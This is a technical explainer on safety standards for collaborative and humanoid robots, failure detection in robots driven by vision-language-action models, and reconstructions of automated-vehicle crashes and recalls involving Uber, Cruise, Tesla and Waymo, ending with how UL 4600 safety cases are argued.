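ISO 10218-2 describes three methods of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. If the person moves at *v_h*, the arm at *v_r*, the system reacts in *t_r*, and the arm then takes *t_s* and a distance *d_s* to stop, the smallest separation is

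S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s

plus allowances for reach and measurement error. With the arm at 2 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, *S* is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 m. At 0.25 m/s it is only about 0.27 m, so an arm that slows down as people approach can keep working much closer to them.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. The standard limits both force and pressure, because a 100-newton push exerts 10 N/cm² through a padded surface of 10 cm² but 200 N/cm² through a metal edge of 0.5 cm². It also distinguishes a blow that pushes an upper arm aside from contact that traps a hand against a table. Stopping the robot arm isn't always enough to protect someone, because an arm that locks its brakes while trapping a hand keeps the hand trapped.

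### When a stop is not safe

A legged robot needs power to stay upright. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg. If a rigid rod of that height and weight started to topple from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor about 1.3 seconds later, with its top moving at 7.3 m/s. The fall would release over 1,100 joules, whereas a 10 kg robot moving at 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. A real humanoid would fall differently because its knees would fold, but cutting power with a category 0 stop would still create a serious hazard.

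A wheeled robot with an arm stays upright without power, but it may be carrying a pan of hot oil. An abrupt stop from walking speed can spill the oil. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop the pan when it loses power, so engineers can instead fit one that needs power to open. ISO 10218 now requires a "normal stop" that brings a machine to rest without, for example, unintentionally releasing its load. However, Part 1 excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

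A home has no safety fence or gate switch, and small children may be present. ISO 10218-1 does not cover robots used in public places or sold as consumer products. The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and are based largely on pain tests with adult volunteers, so they may not be reliable for small children.

ISO 13482 is the standard for robots outside industry, and its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or carry people. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards and reduce them first by design, then by protective measures, and only then by instructions to users. Its safety functions include stopping the robot, limiting its speed, force and working space, and controlling its stability.

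The second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots and adds material on functional safety. According to iTeh Standards, ISO registered the draft for formal approval in July 2025. It was still in the approval phase in mid-2026.

### A standard for robots that can fall over

Until recently, no ISO standard covered humanoid robots working in factories. BSI, the British standards body that carried the proposal to fill this gap, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

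The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid working in a home. Like ISO 10218-1, it also excludes dangerous loads, such as molten metal. A later Part 2 will deal with how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

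Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. She singled out a fall after a loss of power as one of the new hazards. In September 2026, the draft was still under committee review and ISO's voting members had not yet voted on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. ISO has published the draft's scope but no final requirements, so the safe state it will require is still unknown.

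Robot makers are closely involved in writing the standards. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists people from Boston Dynamics and Agility among the leaders of the US delegation. These delegates know better than most how the machines fail, but their employers will have to meet the rules they write.

### What Agility has disclosed about Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed its safety functions as it learned from deployments. The third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with the controller failed.

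Agility Robotics next added an onboard safety controller to its humanoid robot Digit, separate from the main control system, to step in after a software bug or a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop for emergencies and lost communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors keep power until the robot can stop without falling, and that the safety controller's functions meet level d. Agility still considered these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

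Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, and early customers should receive it in the first half of 2027. The robot is meant to work without barriers. When it detects a person, it can move around them, stop, or sit down if they come very close. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* says that a separate safety controller triggers these responses. Sitting reduces the height from which the robot could fall, but sitting down requires working motors, balance control and enough time.

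Stopping whenever a person is near also limits what a humanoid can do. Melonie Wise, a former product chief at Agility, told Tech Briefs that robots whose job is to touch things can hardly do it if their safety principle is never to touch anything. Agility therefore currently aims only for Digit 5 to work in the same space as people but at a safe distance.

The safety function in the guarded cell reads a switch, but Digit 5's has to recognise people. Agility uses AI for this, so the safety function now includes a learned component, which engineers used to keep out of it. Agility says it will need to measure how well these models perform and how well it detects their failures, and to monitor them after deployment. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, would say only that the robot uses several types of vision-based sensor. NVIDIA supplies the safety computer, but its note on using the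 computer for safety is available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how often the robot would fail to detect a person.

### Detecting failure in robots run by vision-language-action models

Researchers are developing separate detectors for failed tasks because a speed limit can't be used to detect that a robot run by a vision-language-action model has grasped the wrong object.

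Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, tested a detector on four models in ten simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 130 reworded instructions per model. The detector measures how strongly each object in the image influences the model's next action. If the instruction mentions a bowl but the stove has most of the influence, the pattern differs from that of a successful run. The detector stops the robot when the difference lasts three seconds.

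The detector stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs, depending on the model, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run. Darwish and colleagues worked out the stops afterwards from recordings, so the experiment didn't test what a robot would have been holding or doing when it stopped. The detector ignores the first two seconds and then waits for three more, so it can't prevent anything that happens in the first five.

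Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, examined whether alarms come early enough to help. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular intervals, then restarted it many times from each saved point. In some restarts the model continued. In others the robot first followed a fixed script: freeze, lower and release anything in the gripper, then back away.

One model failed 66 of 481 task variants. In 14 of those failures, simply continuing from some point would have succeeded at least half the time, by a cautious estimate. Adding the script as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither option met that threshold at any point. The script did not always help. In tests with a deliberately weakened model, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41.

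A simple detector, which raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of the failures but also stopped 7.25% of the successful runs. To see whether these stops were worthwhile, the researchers assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. On average, catching a failure early saved 0.09 resets, while a false stop cost about 1.24, including the repeated attempt. With 6.3 successes for every failure, the highest false-alarm rate at which the detector would pay for itself is

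(0.88 × 0.09) / (6.3 × 1.24) ≈ 1%

The actual rate was seven times that, so never stopping the robot would have been cheaper.

This calculation covers time and resets, not injuries. Every failure in the experiment was a robot that ran out of time, and preventing a single burn would justify many needless resets. The evidence on timing matters more for safety. Among failures that had a last recoverable moment, every detector raised most of its alarms after that moment when the only alternative to stopping was to let the model continue. This is partly because recovery often became impossible early. In the tests of one of the two models, alarms raised at random times were late in about 73% of such failures. Neither experiment used a physical robot. *VLA-FAIL* did, but it measured how accurately and how early its detector raised alarms, not whether a stop prevented harm.

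### Why cars need a different argument

In a guarded cell, a poor failure detector wastes castings and time but doesn't endanger the fitter, because the gate switch works even when the model performs badly. As with runtime assurance in general, engineers can replace the model without recertifying the safety function, as long as the arm, its tools and the cell stay within the original assessment. The guarantee is narrow, since it doesn't cover whether the arm puts the right part on the pallet, but it is strong and fairly easy to verify.

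Simple limits on speed or force can't make a car both safe and useful. A limit of 250 mm/s would prevent most injuries but make the car useless, and no such limit protects a pedestrian from a car moving at 15 m/s. Whether a movement is dangerous depends on who is in front of the car, so the safety function needs perception, prediction and a place to stop. The car's developers therefore have to argue that the whole driving system is safe in its surroundings, including when parts of it fail.

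Humanoids that leave their cells need more of this kind of argument, because they depend on perception to avoid people and on working controls to avoid falling. A separate safety controller still helps, but its certification has to cover how well it detects people. Field experience will accumulate slowly. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but they worked those hours behind barriers. Even if none of their safety functions had failed dangerously in that time, the 3/*n* rule would support only the claim that the dangerous failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the highest rate that level d allows.

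## What have failures on public roads shown?

Several vehicles on public roads have acted on a false or incomplete internal state, and recorded data allow close reconstruction of some cases. The quality of the evidence varies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates crashes and publishes its own findings. The regulator NHTSA publishes recall filings, but the manufacturer writes them, so they give the company's account of its own mistake. Some details have come out only through the press.

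### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software, with a test operator behind the wheel, hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
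|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her and estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | Other | New object, expected to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | New object, expected to stay still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Still after each change, otherwise moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | New object, expected to stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
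| 1.5 | Other | New object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian about 110 m away, which gave the car enough warning. The failure was in how the software used her earlier positions. Tracking software works out an object's speed by comparing its positions over time, but Uber's software stopped using her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. With only one position, it had no speed for her and predicted that she would stay where she was. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.6 m in 2.6 seconds, so when the software first classified her as a bicycle, its prediction was wrong by about a lane's width.

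A stable classification didn't help much either, because while the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed she would travel along the road as they usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crossing. The prediction failed both because the software lost her motion history and because its designers had left this common behaviour out of the specification.

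The braking failed for a different reason. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay, a kind of persistence filter, because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. The delay used up nearly all the remaining time, and the car travelled about 19 m during it.

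When the delay ended, the car still didn't brake hard. Uber's software allowed braking of up to 7 m/s² if that would prevent a collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the software slowed the car gradually and relied on the alert. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 8 m/s (29 km/h), less than half the actual speed. (This ignores the time that brakes need to build up pressure.) To stop before hitting her, it would have had to start braking at least about 1.5 seconds before impact.

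One of two other safeguards was the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are Volvo's estimate of its own product, though the NTSB published them.

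The operator was the last safeguard, but she was looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel too late. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable because Uber had designed a system that depended on her attention and did little to monitor it.

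Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the tracker to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, without needing better sensors.

### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching between 7 and 8 mph, before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries.

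The best technical account is the engineering firm Exponent's report, which Cruise published in January 2024. Cruise paid for the work, so it isn't as independent as an NTSB report, but its findings are unflattering to the company. After a collision, the software had to choose between staying put and moving out of traffic. It classified this collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

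The car had therefore detected the collision but had a wrong description of it and no record of a person underneath. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs remained visible in a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

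A fault check eventually stopped the car. According to Exponent, one of the rear wheels was turning against the pedestrian, and a diagnostic program found that the wheel's speed no longer matched the car's motion. The program, which was written to detect mechanical problems, treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and ordered an immediate stop. This was the right action, even though the program was not responding to the pedestrian.

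Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. Cruise wrote in the recall filing that its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The updated software keeps the car stationary in such cases. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

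If that estimate is right, testing could hardly have revealed the problem. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then, and the expected number of such collisions over that distance is between 0.05 and 0.5. Engineers could have found the hazard more easily by asking what the car should do if it loses track of someone who was in front of it a moment earlier.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision on a busy road, such as one that scrapes a door, because a stopped car risks a second collision. But the car has to decide quickly whether the collision was minor. A more cautious rule would let it move only if it can account for everyone who was near it just before the impact. That would leave some cars stopped in traffic after harmless bumps, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

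A company's early description of a crash can omit the action that a safety engineer would most want to examine. Cruise's first report of the crash to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports.

### Tesla and reduced visibility, 2024 to 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name, so a human must supervise it and take over when it fails. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

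NHTSA has been examining that monitor since October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened this stage, alleges that the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

The inquiry covers nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

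In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the errors in these crashes either stayed latent (undetected) or were detected too late for anyone to act. Before the alert, if one came, the driver may have had little reason to doubt the car.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA's stated concern covers both the original and later versions of the monitor. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

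The count of nine crashes is also probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Calculating a crash rate would also require mileage, and NHTSA has since asked Tesla for monthly figures in each driving mode.

That request was part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 questions dated 2 July. Several of the questions concern the properties that make a detector useful. NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. It asks for the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms in Tesla's tests, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data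 contained. It also asks which poor conditions the system can't recognise at all.

Other questions are about the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections. It also asked why Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert might be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, since drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, but a distracted driver might not notice it. The public documents don't contain the data needed to decide between these possibilities.

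The letter mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar helped, but inferring more would be rash.

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous, which puts the responsibility for a missed obstacle on the driver. It has also claimed that it has solved the technical problem, at least for glare. In public statements, including an April 2025 earnings call, it described a method called direct photon counting, which uses the camera's light measurements more directly and supposedly eliminates the degradation. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim and a list of the cars that have the feature.

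Some of Tesla's publicity is hard to reconcile with relying on a driver to make up for a failing monitor. When someone said that Tesla's FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied in a post quoted by NHTSA that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency observes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A supervising driver can make up for a failing monitor only if she is already watching the road as closely as she would without one.

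Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's July letter, in which the agency still called the defect "alleged". An engineering analysis can end in a recall or be closed without one. The evidence so far supports the claim that the monitor failed in particular crashes, but it doesn't establish how often the monitor fails or whether the current version is better.

### Waymo and the officer's signal, May 2026

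On 8 May 2026, a driverless Waymo car came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The most detailed account comes from AutoSpies (2026), a car news site that summarised Waymo's later recall filing.

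NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a crash report that Waymo had to file soon afterwards, probably describes the same event, although the day is redacted in the published copy. Waymo wrote that its car stopped at an intersection in Austin, Texas, where officers were directing traffic, and went ahead once the cross traffic had cleared. A car that an officer had waved through then came from the side, and the two collided after the Waymo car slowed to yield. The report gives a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, though both vehicles had to be towed away. It doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, so someone who read only that report would take the crash for an ordinary misjudgement about who had priority.

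AutoSpies interprets the incident to mean that the car "apparently forgot" the order when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo said in a statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, that the car had followed directions from an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. That establishes the order of events but leaves at least three explanations open.

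The software could have deleted the officer and his signal once other vehicles hid him from the sensors. This would be lost state, as when a tracker drops the cyclist behind the parked lorry after a second. Alternatively, the car could have kept a record of the signal but followed a faulty rule that let it expire or ranked a clear intersection above it. The car could also have failed to recognise the signal if the officer repeated it when he came back into view.

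All three produce the same movement, so investigators can't tell them apart from the crash alone. They could with Waymo's logs, which should show whether the stop order was still in the car's internal state when it moved. The repair depends on the cause, because lengthening the tracker's memory by five seconds fixes nothing if the rule discards the order anyway.

A human driver would normally treat the signal as lasting until the officer changes it. Software can do the same by latching the order, as a supervisor latches its backup controller. The hard part is deciding what releases the car. If only another gesture from the same officer can release it, the car may still be waiting after he has left. A timeout prevents that, but if a long queue of traffic hides the officer, the car could again drop the order while it still applies. Asking a remote worker is a reasonable compromise for a car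 that has already stopped.

Perception also contributed, because the car's sensors couldn't detect the vehicle behind the obstruction. A supervisor that treats hidden space as occupied would have made the car edge forward, which gives some protection even if the car has lost its record of why it was waiting.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash. It filed the recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Six months is a long time to fix a known fault in a fleet that can receive software over the air, although the public record doesn't show how many cars still lacked the correction at each stage or how often the situation arose.

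### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In 2025, a Waymo car driving in Georgia without a human supervisor on board stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it. According to NHTSA (2025), the car passed close to children getting off on one side, then drove past the extended stop arm on the other.

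Waymo explained the cause in December 2025, in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to stop obstructing it.

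On this account, the cars recognised the buses but then made two errors. They predicted that the buses were trying to move, and they followed a rule that gave more weight to clearing the buses' path than to waiting for their lights to go off. Waymo stressed in the filing that the sensors and collision-avoidance functions kept working, and it reported no collisions. That reduces the risk, but a car has very little time to react to a child who runs out from in front of a bus.

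The obstruction feature had been in the software before the August release without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous when engineers changed the separate module that predicts intentions. The fleet's earlier miles around school buses were therefore weak evidence about the new release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It said the cars then no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying put. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. By then, police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour.

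The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November after Waymo had reported the software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, but that can't explain an incident on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. The district cited that incident as proof that the changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The NTSB has opened its own investigation of the Austin incidents, including two in January 2026, but had not determined a probable cause when it published its notice.

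NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, on Friday, 6 November 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's had documented six (CNA, 2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

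The incidents after the remedy show that the correction didn't remove every cause. They don't show that it had no effect, even though they were the majority. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, and the later period was much longer. If there had been 10 violations in the first two months and 15 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the remedy even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.5. Schools were also watching for Waymo cars by then, which may have raised the later count.

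Waymo replies that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour and has "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because those months include the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it and the police act. The first event on Waymo's own list didn't lead to a citation.

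The later violations may have a different cause from the one in the recall filing. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. The article comes from an aggregator, so it is a weak source. If its account is right, the car drove on because of the worker's mistake, and no change to the rule about obstructing buses would have prevented that. NHTSA's query is meant to find what caused the incidents after the remedy. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say how many came from the original fault.

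Human drivers pass school buses too, and security videos from some of the incidents show them doing so alongside the automated cars, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo has claimed that its corrected software does better than people. The comparison is relevant to the total risk to children, but it doesn't excuse a known fault in thousands of cars, because one correct update would fix them all, which isn't possible with human drivers.

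### Wrong rules and accurate beliefs

Two other Waymo recalls help distinguish a bad rule from a bad internal state. In one of them, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The cars detected the flooding accurately enough but responded wrongly, so neither a better camera nor a monitor for degraded sensing would have helped. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident in San Antonio.

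Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" to failing to recognise the zone. The first cause is a wrong rule and the second is poor perception, but the public can't tell from this wording what share of the incidents each one caused.

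The problem returned in the autumn, with eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Stopping freeway use changes the operational design domain (ODD) but does not repair the fault. It is the most dependable response described here because it works whether the cause is the rule or the perception, as long as the cars stay within the ODD.

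Despite these failures, the overall fleet record is good. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and independent counts also show fewer injury crashes. Uber and Cruise have both stopped developing their own robotaxis. In the table, "detected" means that the vehicle recognised that its own state was inadequate, not that it detected an object on the road.

| Case | Kind of degradation | Detected by the vehicle? | Response |
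|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Lost motion history; no allowance for people crossing away from a crossing | No; it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact | Held back braking for one second, then slowed gently |
| Cruise, 2023 | Misclassified collision; person under the car not tracked | No, until a wheel-speed check reported a fault | Pulled over with her underneath, then stopped |
| Tesla, nine crashes under investigation | Cameras impaired by glare, fog or dust | Not at all, or just before impact, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed | Gave the driver a late alert or none |
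| Waymo, officer's signal, 2026 | Lost stop order, wrong rule for ending it, or missed signal; approaching car hidden | Apparently not | Moved off, then slowed to yield |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrong prediction about the bus and wrong priority; causes after the remedy unknown | No; Waymo's monitoring found it afterwards | Drove past the bus |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | None evident; the rule was wrong | Not applicable; the car detected the possible flood | Slowed but did not stop |
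| Waymo, freeway roadworks, 2026 | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Not stated | Entered at speed; Waymo later withdrew its cars from freeways |

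## How does a safety case argue that a vehicle will not act on a degraded state?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer uses it to argue that the system's safeguards are enough together, which a list of them doesn't show. Uber's test car, for example, had an alert and a human operator, and Waymo's robotaxis had collision avoidance that kept working while they drove past school buses. Other industries wrote safety cases long before anyone tried to write one for a driverless car. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its method, notes that these industries often did so only after a disaster.

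### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The van detects a frozen lidar within half a second." The evidence might be 300 tests in which engineers froze the lidar on purpose. The argument is the explanation of why those tests support the claim, for instance because they included every kind of freeze the lidar's maker has recorded. An assumption is something the case relies on without proof, such as "A lidar freezes at most once in 10,000 hours." *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021), by the driverless lorry developer Aurora, calls an argument without evidence "baseless" and evidence without an argument "trivial".

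Most of the important claims are too broad to test directly, so engineers split them into subclaims until each one is narrow enough to check against evidence. They often draw the result as a tree. The splits need as much scrutiny as the tests. Separate tests of a camera, a lidar and a radar don't show that a van copes with sensor failures in general if nobody has tested two sensors failing together.

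A defeater is a fact that makes a claim false or stops the evidence from supporting it. For example, suppose the engineers simulated a frozen lidar by unplugging it, but real lidars freeze by sending the same scan repeatedly. All 300 test results could then be correct without showing how the vehicle responds to a repeated scan.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, the main standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, assumes that nobody supervises the driving. Its current edition added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

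Its core is a series of numbered clauses, each listing "prompt elements" that the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall. The prompts on degraded states are spread over several chapters. One covers faults, hazards and risks, another covers sensing, perception and machine learning, and the dependability chapter covers degraded operation, redundancy, fault detection and timing.

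The prompts say what to address and leave the level of performance open. For example, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably has to report at least how often it misses objects and how often it detects ghost objects, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains from a draft of the first edition. But no rate counts as a fail. (The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on faults, sensors and object tracking, so details of the draft may be out of date.)

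The scope statement of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023) describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of prompts as not exhaustive. A team could therefore answer every prompt and still overlook a hazard.

UL 4600 also sets no pass mark for the vehicle's overall risk, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, said that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero. The developer decides what is acceptably low. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen explain that a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and that "acceptable" means enough to reach the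 risk level set in that same safety case.

UL 4600 is in a sense circular, because each developer sets the risk limit it is judged against. Two companies could both conform even if one tolerates a hundred times as much risk as the other. But nobody has agreed on a limit that a standard could impose, and a developer must write down and justify its own, which gives critics something definite to dispute. The standard also highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards.

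According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, the assessor who checks the safety case must be independent of the work but may be an employee of the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts assess the technical substance. The developer doesn't have to show the case to the public or to any other outsider.

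### An invented example: the frozen lidar

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless delivery vans on city streets at up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). Each van has cameras, a radar and a front lidar that scans ten times a second. Sometimes a lidar freezes and keeps sending its last scan, so the van's internal state shows the road as it was when the lidar froze.

The top claim is that the van does not continue a manoeuvre on a degraded state long enough to cause unreasonable risk. The company splits this claim into five subclaims.

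| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of degradation are identified | Hazard analysis, the lidar maker's failure records, incidents in other fleets | A van fails in a way that is not on the list |
| Each kind is detected in time or tolerated | Tests with repeated scans; drives with one sensor switched off | Half the scan freezes, and the monitor doesn't notice |
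| The response works while the van is degraded | Stops on a test track with the lidar frozen, including on bends and wet roads | The stopping program needs the lidar to stay in its lane |
| The safeguards are sufficiently independent | Wiring diagrams, tests that cut each power supply, a review of shared software | One fuse supplies both the lidar and the computer that checks it |
| The assumptions hold in service | Fleet records compared with limits set in advance | Lidars freeze more than twice as often as assumed |

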